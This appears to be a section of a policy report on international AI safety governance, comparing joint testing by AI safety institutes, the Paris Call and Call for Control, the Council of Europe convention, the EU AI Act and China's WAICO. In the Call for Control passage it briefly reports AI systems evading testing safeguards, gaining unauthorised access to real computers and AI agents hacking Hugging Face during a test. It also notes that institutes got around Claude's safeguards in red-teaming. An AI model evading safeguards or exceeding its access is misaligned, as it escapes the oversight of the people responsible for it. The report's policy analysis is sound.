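*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by annotating answers and later designed ten fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing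 exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues class its role as carrying out tests that others had designed. The United States did not take part in the third exercise.

If the network grows under this division of labour, a new member without the computing power or model access to run tests would have to trust the results of members that have them. China has both, but existing members might not accept tests run by a Chinese institute.

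### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Some institutes also work in pairs. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, for example, reports that South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during ordinary customer-service and office work. The agreement between the United States and Britain is the most extensive.

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety testing on 1 April 2024, seven months before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched. The two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to align their methods, share information about the capabilities and risks of advanced models, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

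In November 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published results for OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. For Claude, they also tested the built-in safeguards and got around them in most cases, using publicly known techniques.

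In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to let the American institute test new models before and after release. The memorandum itself gave the institutes no right to see these models. The bilateral work included unreleased frontier models, which neither of the network's first two tests did, only because the two governments and two companies trusted one another enough to allow it.

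### Whether China has a link to the network

China is not a member of the network and has no formal link to it. In July 2026 the network had the same ten members as at its launch. No Chinese institute appears among the participants in the second and third tests, although both covered Mandarin. In the second test, Singapore tested the models in Mandarin and Australia ran an independent check.

China has a possible counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of Chinese research institutions that presented itself abroad in early 2025. It has not joined the network and has no say in its work. Chinese laboratories can still read the network's guide and download many of the prompts from the second test, which Singapore's institute published.

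### The Call for Control

The Call for Control is more ambitious than the Hiroshima code because it raises the idea of a new international institution. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computers. That summer, AI agents had hacked the American company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test.

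The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests, each addressed to a different group:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
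- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, described the leaders as urging binding safety measures, but their wording is weaker. They ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a legislature or regulator can make testing mandatory, and the signatories do not promise to pass laws requiring it. They also do not define the thresholds. Still, their third request is unusual among the allied texts because it concerns verification by a body that would be open to every UN member, including China.

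The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Seven of the countries are outside the usual Western group: Kenya, South Africa, the UAE, Bahrain, Türkiye, Singapore and Kazakhstan, a WAICO signatory. The statement remains open unconditionally to leaders of other countries, so Xi Jinping could endorse it without joining an organisation or accepting a treaty.

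Several large allies did not sign, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported France's absence in its headline. That same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Other critics wanted more. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' warnings but argued that countries should act at once through their own laws. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. He wants every country to license advanced systems, make companies liable for harm, and bar from its market any developer that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This would let a group of countries with large markets put pressure on foreign developers without waiting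 for the United States or China, or for the agreement between states that the Call's approach depends on.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. Unlike the Call for Control, the resulting declaration was signed by companies as well as governments.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) officially lists nine governments and nine companies. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

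Early reports listed six countries and ten companies, matching the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Canada noted that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that the list was still changing. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain have since been added. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains why. The Canadian list also names four supporting organisations, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

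The Dutch text and the version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The word appears only in the introduction, and none of the commitments in any of the versions sets up a means of verification.

No part of the declaration is legally binding. Within it, though, the signatories promise some things and merely acknowledge others, as the verbs show.

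| Subject | Who | Verb | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating frontier models | All | "are committed to establishing" | Promise |
| Publishing non-sensitive findings | All | "agree to publish" | Promise |
| Following national safety standards | All | "commit to ensure" | Promise |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | Acknowledgement |
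| Disclosing capabilities and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Promise |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Developers | "commit to … support" | Promise, heavily qualified |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Promise |
| Removal of safeguards from open models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Acknowledgement |
| Monitoring and internal red-teaming | Developers | "recognize the importance" | Acknowledgement |
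| Common incident categories and timely alerts | All | "recognize the value" | Acknowledgement |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Promise |

The signatories promise to build a common evaluation framework but give no date for it. The framework would be based on shared technical standards and focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The signatories also say the evaluation network could help make results comparable between countries, which gives the network a possible role beyond its ten members.

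The promise to publish non-sensitive findings is more concrete, because signatories agreed to use a standard format and create a public repository. Nobody has defined "non-sensitive", however, so each government or company can decide what to withhold. The promise to follow safety standards has a similar gap, because it covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The EU's AI Act has binding rules for general-purpose models, but developers have nothing to comply with where a government has not set or recognised any standards.

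Developers' firmest promise is to build mechanisms to stop a model's operation, including during training and internal use, before the public has access to it. But it covers only operations "within their control". A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. For those copies, the developers only acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

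The developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence includes a second "as appropriate" and a reference to existing practices. A company that already allows outside testing can therefore continue as before, and one that refuses can argue that testing was not appropriate.

The alert system is weaker than its heading suggests because it doesn't require anyone to report a given kind of incident to anyone else by a given time. Signatories say they "are committed to" information sharing and early warning, and they describe rapid alerts as essential. But on specific measures, they only "recognize the value" of common incident categories, timely reports, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

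### CeSIA's objection

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit that campaigns for binding limits on AI, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported the criticism and noted that the signatories had set no shared risk limits. Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had argued in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, evaded or ignored. It wants an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to set common red lines for AI and check that developers respect them.

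Macron defended the declaration on the day it was signed, though not in response to CeSIA. He said everyone at the meeting had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, sharing of alerts, and the responsibility of developers. The declaration's wording supports this on evaluation and partly on responsibility, but hardly at all on alerts. CeSIA is right that a company could keep every promise in the declaration and still release a model that most experts thought too dangerous. But a red-lines agency would need agreed tests and incident categories before it could enforce anything, and the Paris signatories have at least said they want them.

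### Prospects for including China

China could easily join most of these arrangements. The Call for Control and the Paris Call are open to new signatories. The OECD accepts reports from any organisation, so Z.ai or the maker of Kimi could file one without the Chinese government signing anything. The evaluation network would be harder to join, since it has admitted no new member since its launch and the United States would probably resist a Chinese application.

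China would gain little by joining, which is the harder problem. The OECD's reports and the network's guide are free for anyone to read, and the Paris repository would be too, so none of these benefits is reserved for members. The remaining incentives are reputation and fear. A Chinese developer might file a report to reassure foreign customers, and the Chinese government might join if it came to see a dangerous model as a threat it could not handle alone. Signing would also be easy for China, since the texts demand little and do not criticise it.

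Some commitments are easier for other parties to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has filed a report with the OECD, but not whether the report is true. Shared tests are better evidence, because a second institute can repeat them and compare the results, as Australia and Japan did in the second joint test. That example doesn't show whether rivals could use such tests. A shutdown mechanism is the hardest to confirm, since an outsider would need access to the developer's systems.

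Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta and the Chinese companies did not. Neither the United States nor China signed either of the 2026 texts, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting. The American companies' promises therefore have no backing from their own government, and their signatures do nothing to bring in their Chinese competitors. The United States still belongs to the evaluation network and was on the October 2025 list of Friends Group members, but both groups were formed before Trump returned to office. It has been more willing to stay in technical groups than to sign new political commitments on safety.

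Linking these arrangements to Chinese practice is therefore more promising than widening their membership. Chinese developers could adopt the same report format, test methods or incident categories without Beijing endorsing an allied declaration. The next opening may come in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, which includes both the United States and China. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards to that group.

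## Binding rules from the Council of Europe and the European Union

No court can enforce the allied safety declarations, but two European instruments have more legal weight. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, though it is not yet in force. The EU's AI Act already binds companies that put AI on the European market, including foreign ones. China would have to ask to join the convention, but the EU can apply the Act to Chinese companies without China's agreement.

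### What the convention requires

The Council's 46 members drafted the convention with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Mexico but not China. They opened it for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) describes the non-European participants as states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation.

The Council of Europe's convention text (2024) places its duties on governments. Each party must have measures that keep AI activities consistent with its existing human rights obligations. The convention creates no new human rights, so each party's duties depend partly on the treaties it has already joined. Parties must also try to stop people using AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or judicial independence.

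The rules on remedies are more concrete. If a public agency uses AI to refuse someone a welfare payment, for example, the government must make sure that the agency keeps records of the system, that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that an authority will hear a complaint.

Governments must also have measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include testing systems before first use "where appropriate". Each party must consider whether some uses call for a ban, but decides this for itself. The convention sets no capability limits for frontier models and has no specific rules on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

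### Companies and national security

A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act.

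According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures can count as appropriate. The United States could therefore ratify the convention without placing any new legal duty on OpenAI or Google.

The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It does cover ordinary policing, unless national security is at stake.

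Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption covers much of the period when a laboratory trains a frontier model and tests it internally, and a loss of control could begin then. The parties are still supposed to exchange information about significant risks that arise in research.

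### How the parties would check on each other

The convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, made up of all its parties. Each government must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding, as the explanatory report confirms. It has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Each party must also give one or more independent domestic bodies the power to oversee compliance, so most of the checking would take place within each state.

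### Signatures without force

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) lists the same 21 and only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention is not yet in force.

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three member states. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May.

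No EU country has signed the convention separately, though the EU's ratification commits them in areas where the EU has power to act. Georgia has signed both the convention and WAICO's founding agreement, so at least one government has seen no conflict between the two.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden on the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. Under the customary law of treaties, the United States should avoid acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, but it does not have to carry out the convention's provisions. Ratification would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can abandon a signature, as Trump did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019.

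### The accession procedure

When the convention opened, the Council of Europe announced that countries "from all over the world" would be eligible to join. The accession article is more restrictive. The eleven outside states that helped to draft the text, such as Australia and Mexico, may sign without an invitation. Every other non-member needs one. The procedure, which the Council of Europe's Treaty Office (2025) sets out in a note for applicants, runs as follows:

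1. The convention enters into force. Nobody can receive an invitation before then.
2. The applicant's foreign minister, or a diplomat acting on the government's instructions, writes to the Council's Secretary General. The Council could invite a state on its own initiative, but by custom the state asks first.
3. The Council's secretariat consults all 46 member states, including those that have not joined the convention, and any parties from outside the Council.
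4. Every party to the convention must consent.
5. The Committee of Ministers, in which each member state has a representative, takes the decision. It needs a two-thirds majority, or 31 votes if all 46 members vote. The parties that sit on the Committee must also be unanimous.
6. The invited state has five years to deposit its instrument of accession in Strasbourg. The convention binds it after the same three-month wait.

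A non-member that joins must also help to pay for the Conference of the Parties.

### Where a Chinese application would probably stop

China cannot currently join the convention, which will not enter into force until four more signatories ratify it. Even then, China would have to want to apply, and it most likely would not.

The difficulty for China is the duty to protect democratic institutions. The explanatory report links that phrase to features "common to all democratic countries", such as free and fair elections, a range of political parties and independent media. China's constitution makes the leadership of the Communist Party the defining feature of its political system. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told Chinese judges to resist Western ideas such as judicial independence and the separation of powers.

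China could not join the convention and opt out of these duties, because the only reservation allowed is for federal states, and China is not one. It could argue that its existing laws already satisfied the text, and the Conference of the Parties would have no power to overrule that argument. But the parties would have heard it before deciding whether to admit China, and any one of them could block the application. China would need the consent of the EU and, if Ukraine ratifies, of Ukraine, which accuses Chinese companies of helping Russia's war effort.

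China has been a party since 2016 to a convention on tax assistance that the Council of Europe drew up with the OECD, though it has not joined the Council's cybercrime convention. Unlike the AI convention, the tax convention did not require China to take a position on elections or courts. The AI convention's subject is therefore a larger obstacle to China's joining than its Council of Europe origin.

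China could link to the convention more easily than it could join. The convention encourages parties to include outside states when they exchange information about AI risks, and China could take part without being invited to join. But the exchanges would concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the subjects on which China and the parties agree least.

### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

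The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its headquarters. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people inside it use the output of their AI systems. Placing a model on the market includes giving it away in the course of business. If Z.ai publishes a model's weights on a site where people in the EU can download them, it can have duties under the Act even if it has no European office or paying customers.

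Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Free and open-source models are exempt from the representative rule and much of the documentation, unless they carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

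Providers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, including by red-teaming, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that these providers must address. Several of these risks overlap with the concerns that China endorsed at Bletchley.

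### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer may still argue that the model is not dangerous enough to count as a systemic risk.

A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters that the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

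6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold, although the model came close to the best American models at the time. Compute is easy to define in law, but it is an imperfect measure of danger, and developers short of chips have a strong reason to use less of it. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, using other evidence such as its capabilities and number of users. Newer Chinese models may exceed the threshold, but regulators would need the developers' training records to be sure.

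### The code of practice and its signatories

The Act states the duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

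The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes one of the code's safety commitments, which requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. The company must then give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. None of the allied declarations covers a company's internal organisation in this much detail.

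The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the list.

A separate code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and reports sometimes confuse the two. Zhang (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts about 190 signatories to the labelling code, including Meta. No Chinese developer of large models signed this code either. Zhang names only one Chinese signatory, the computer maker Lenovo.

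### Enforcement and Chinese developers

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum is €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million, such as a young laboratory. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and had revenue of about $137 billion in its 2025 financial year, could be fined up to about $4 billion.

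The Commission does not appear to have used these powers against a Chinese developer so far, but Italian regulators have acted against one, DeepSeek, under other laws. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. A year later Italy's competition authority closed a consumer-protection case when DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false answers. The second case suggests that a Chinese developer will sometimes adjust its product for European regulators, at least when the change is easy to make.

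The AI Act could require more costly changes and bring developers into conflict with their own government. China's data security law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If Beijing applied that rule to a Commission request for training records, the developer could not obey both. Zhang sees a similar dilemma in the labelling code. Signing it to win European customers might lead Beijing to restrict the export of frontier model weights, while staying out would mean higher compliance costs and less influence over the rules.

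Enforcement also takes staff and time. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of the Commission's work. Downloaded models make enforcement harder because a Chinese model may be built into another company's product. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, reports that regulators worry some businesses are unknowingly taking on the risk of using such models.

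### Consent and reach

An EU document on EU Monitor describes the AI Act as the main EU law for implementing the Council of Europe's AI convention. Other parties can implement the convention with much weaker rules, so ratifying it does not commit them to the Act's duties.

| | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | States that ratify, once it is in force | Companies that supply the EU market |
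| China's consent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| China's voice | A seat in the Conference, if it joined | No vote on the rules |
| Frontier models | No specific duties | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| Checks | Government reports and national oversight | Evaluation by the Commission, with fines |
| Main gaps | Defence, national security, unreleased research | Military uses and models kept out of Europe |

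The AI Act is much the stronger of the two for frontier safety. It applies to the companies that build the models, gives an outside authority the means to check them, and offers them access to a market of some 450 million people in return. A Chinese developer that wants European customers might accept duties that its government would never accept in a treaty.

But China's government has no part in writing, amending or interpreting the Act's rules, though it can lobby the EU or complain at the World Trade Organization. It therefore has little reason to help enforce them, and the European Commission would need its help to inspect a laboratory in Beijing. The Act also places no duty on China's government as a developer or military user of AI, and limits on what a state itself does with AI require that state's consent.

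### Models that never reach Europe

Critics of relying on market rules point out that developers can avoid them by staying out of the market. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has released models under licences that exclude the EU, and Meta did not license some of its Llama models to companies based there. A laboratory that keeps its most capable model for internal use, or sells it only in China, may have no duties under the Act, even though the model could still help someone attack a European hospital.

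One reply draws on what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because running separate versions of a product costs too much. The effect is more plausible for some duties than for others. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in Europe has tested the same model for every market, but it can easily limit labels, filters and complaint procedures to European users. The effect also works only on companies that want to sell in Europe.

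Many Chinese developers probably do. Zhang describes growing European demand for their cheap open-weight models. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen into some of its industrial software. American export controls in June 2026 strengthened this demand by showing European customers that Washington could cut off their access to American models.

The Commission's guidelines close part of the licence gap. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, that company takes on the duties of the model's provider. This protects European customers but does not stop a criminal from ignoring the licence and running the model elsewhere.

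A further reply is that other large markets could adopt similar rules, leaving developers with fewer places to sell an untested model. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Aguirre proposed a similar approach in response to the Call for Control. Wider adoption would increase the pressure on companies that sell abroad, but China's home market is large enough to support developers that sell only there, and foreign market rules do not apply to military laboratories.

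The objection therefore holds for secret, military and purely domestic models, and for copies held by people who ignore the law. It is weaker for commercial developers that want foreign customers. The EU is also still seeking an agreement between governments. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised in autumn 2026 to keep pursuing one despite American opposition, according to Uuk.

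## China's own organisation and its terms for cooperation

Any limit on the Chinese government's own use of AI needs its consent. China has set out its terms for cooperation in several documents since 2023. It wants an equal voice for every state, a central role for the UN, help for developing countries and an end to restrictions on technology. WAICO, which China founded in July 2026, follows those terms closely. Safety is one of its purposes, but members take on no specific duty to test or limit frontier models.

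### What China asks for

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls and two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative is a short statement of principles built around sovereign equality, under which every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have the same right to develop and use AI. The reference to social systems conflicts with any entry test based on democracy, such as the one implied by the Council of Europe's convention.

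China also used the Initiative to oppose "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" (its usual term for sanctions and export controls) that disrupt supply chains. These objections would also apply to Pax Silica, which did not exist yet.

The Initiative also covers safety. In it, China asked governments to test AI systems and grade them by risk, and asked developers to keep AI under human control and open to review. China also backed UN talks on an international institution to govern AI, almost three years before the Call for Control raised a similar idea.

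Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point Action Plan and the proposal for WAICO in July 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the plan's principles as benefiting the people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Most of the thirteen points concern development, such as computing infrastructure, data and the use of AI in industry. One point deals mainly with safety and proposes risk assessments, a widely accepted safety framework, and sharing information about threats.

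Official statements in 2026 put development first. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists WAICO's three areas of work: providing training and technology to countries that lack them, matching AI supply with demand, and supporting the UN. The report also includes a promise that joining will not affect members' cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. In November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again described the focus as practical cooperation with the Global South, according to the business news site Yicai (2026).

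African states welcomed the Initiative at a summit in Beijing in September 2024 and joined China in opposing technological monopolies, according to Lingua Sinica's *AI Governance Agreement*. China agreed at the same summit to support 20 digital projects in Africa, so the endorsement came with material benefits. But many of these countries also have their own reasons to complain about unequal access. They have little computing power, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped their chip purchases.

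### The founding agreement

China and 28 other states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Lingua Sinica names them all:

- **Asia:** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.
- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela.
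- **Europe:** Belarus, Russia and Serbia.

Eight more states signed at the end of July, and by November China counted 38 founding members, none of them a major Western economy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not a UN agency. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

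Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. The organisation's four purposes are to make AI available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap in access, and deal jointly with AI's risks while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. It may work only on civilian AI. Its functions include building a platform to match supply with demand, aligning members' rules and technical standards, and encouraging an open-source ecosystem.

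Magliveras mentions no duty to test a model before release, report an incident or stop a dangerous training run. The closest provisions are the organisation's general purpose of addressing risks and its function of aligning rules and standards, which members could later use to agree on safety tests. Support for open source could make safety harder to ensure, since users can remove an open model's safeguards.

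Some Chinese scholars want WAICO to do much more. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), published eight days after the signing, the legal scholar Jianyun Huang argued that WAICO should be able to set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. Huang also proposed a facility for evaluating frontier models and a framework treaty to which states would add stricter protocols over time. The signed agreement includes none of these, although its Council can create subsidiary bodies, which could in principle include a testing facility.

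The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications, far fewer than the sixty that the high seas treaty needed. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement, making China the first state to do so. WAICO will legally exist once two more states ratify.

### Voting, money and admission

WAICO has two organs, the Council and the Secretariat. All members sit on the Council, which makes decisions at plenary sessions and elects its own chairperson, taking geographical balance into account. At least two-thirds of the members must attend a session for its decisions to count. The Council first seeks consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, a motion passes with the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

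The table shows what this means when the minimum number of members attend and all of them vote.

| WAICO members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras says a motion would need 13 votes with 29 members, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13, so it would need 14. He also warns that one vote could pass a decision if WAICO starts with three members. That could happen only if the second member present abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes.

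Under these rules, China has one vote among about forty and no veto. The United States would have the same if it joined, which fits the Chinese principle of sovereign equality and gives the United States a strong reason to stay out. China's influence would have to come from things such as its role as host, its money and the technology it can offer.

The funding rules allow for that influence. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts states into classes, with a separate one for the poorest. WAICO may also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they may not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese technology company could therefore pay for a training programme that used its own models, if the Council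 agreed.

Any state may apply to join WAICO, and Article 10 sets no criteria. WAICO's Council decides on applications, presumably under its ordinary voting rule, so no single member could keep an applicant out. The Council of Europe's convention is much harder to join, since any party can block a newcomer. The EU has no obvious way into WAICO because it is not a state, although its member countries could apply. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice, but must still pay what it owes.

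### A classification from before the signing

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried in June 2026 to place WAICO among the existing institutions. They compared fifteen AI governance texts and bodies by who can join and what each is for. They gave each one a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, then combined five of these:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

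Scores can range from −2 to +3. WAICO scored +2, the same as a 2025 statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies. The UN's AI bodies scored 0, the evaluation network −1, the Council of Europe's convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. WAICO also received the top score for breadth of membership. Only one other case, China's 2023 Initiative, combined open membership with a strong tilt towards sovereignty and development, and it is not an organisation.

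Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO could become the basis of a second centre of AI governance. They think its most likely role would be to help developing countries agree on positions to take into larger forums, more than to write competing rules.

The formula subtracts safety from development, as if more of one meant less of the other. An organisation with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for rights, would also score +2. The score therefore shows that WAICO's overall emphasis differs from that of Western bodies, but not that WAICO neglects safety. The researchers also scored WAICO from founding statements, while several of the bodies they compared it with had detailed legal texts. They did not formally test whether other people would assign the same scores.

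In June, nobody outside the negotiations could know WAICO's final rules or members. The study gave it one point out of five for formal structure. The July agreement gave WAICO a charter, a secretariat, voting and funding rules, and a defined membership, so it would now score much higher on that measure, although it has yet to start work.

As the researchers predicted, WAICO attracted mostly developing countries and imposed no political condition on entry. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. Only three of WAICO's 29 original signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both.

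### States on both sides

None of the ten San Francisco signatories was among the 37 states that had signed the WAICO agreement by 1 August. The overlap with WAICO's signatories is larger for allied texts that require less or deal with safety.

| State in WAICO | Allied arrangements it has also joined or signed |
|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica, Call for Control |
| Kenya | Evaluation network, Hiroshima Friends Group, Call for Control |
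| South Africa | Call for Control |
| Serbia, Brunei, Vietnam | Hiroshima Friends Group |
| Georgia | Council of Europe convention, signed but not ratified |

The AI Opportunity statement is the closest of the allied texts to WAICO in subject. Both promote the spread of AI to countries that do not build their own, but the American text supports exports of the signatories' AI stack, while WAICO's matching platform would help Chinese suppliers reach the same customers. A government could reasonably sign both and compare the offers.

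Kenya is best placed to link the two sides on safety because it is the only member of the evaluation network that has signed the WAICO agreement. It could propose that WAICO adopt the network's published guide, or that both groups describe incidents in the same way. Neither step would require Washington to approve a Chinese application. But Kenya has no record of running a model in the joint tests, so it could share methods more easily than it could vouch for results.

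Kazakhstan has political access to both camps. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev spoke at the Shanghai conference and praised China's leadership, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also signed the Call for Control. Kazakhstan could host talks or introduce the same proposal in two groups.

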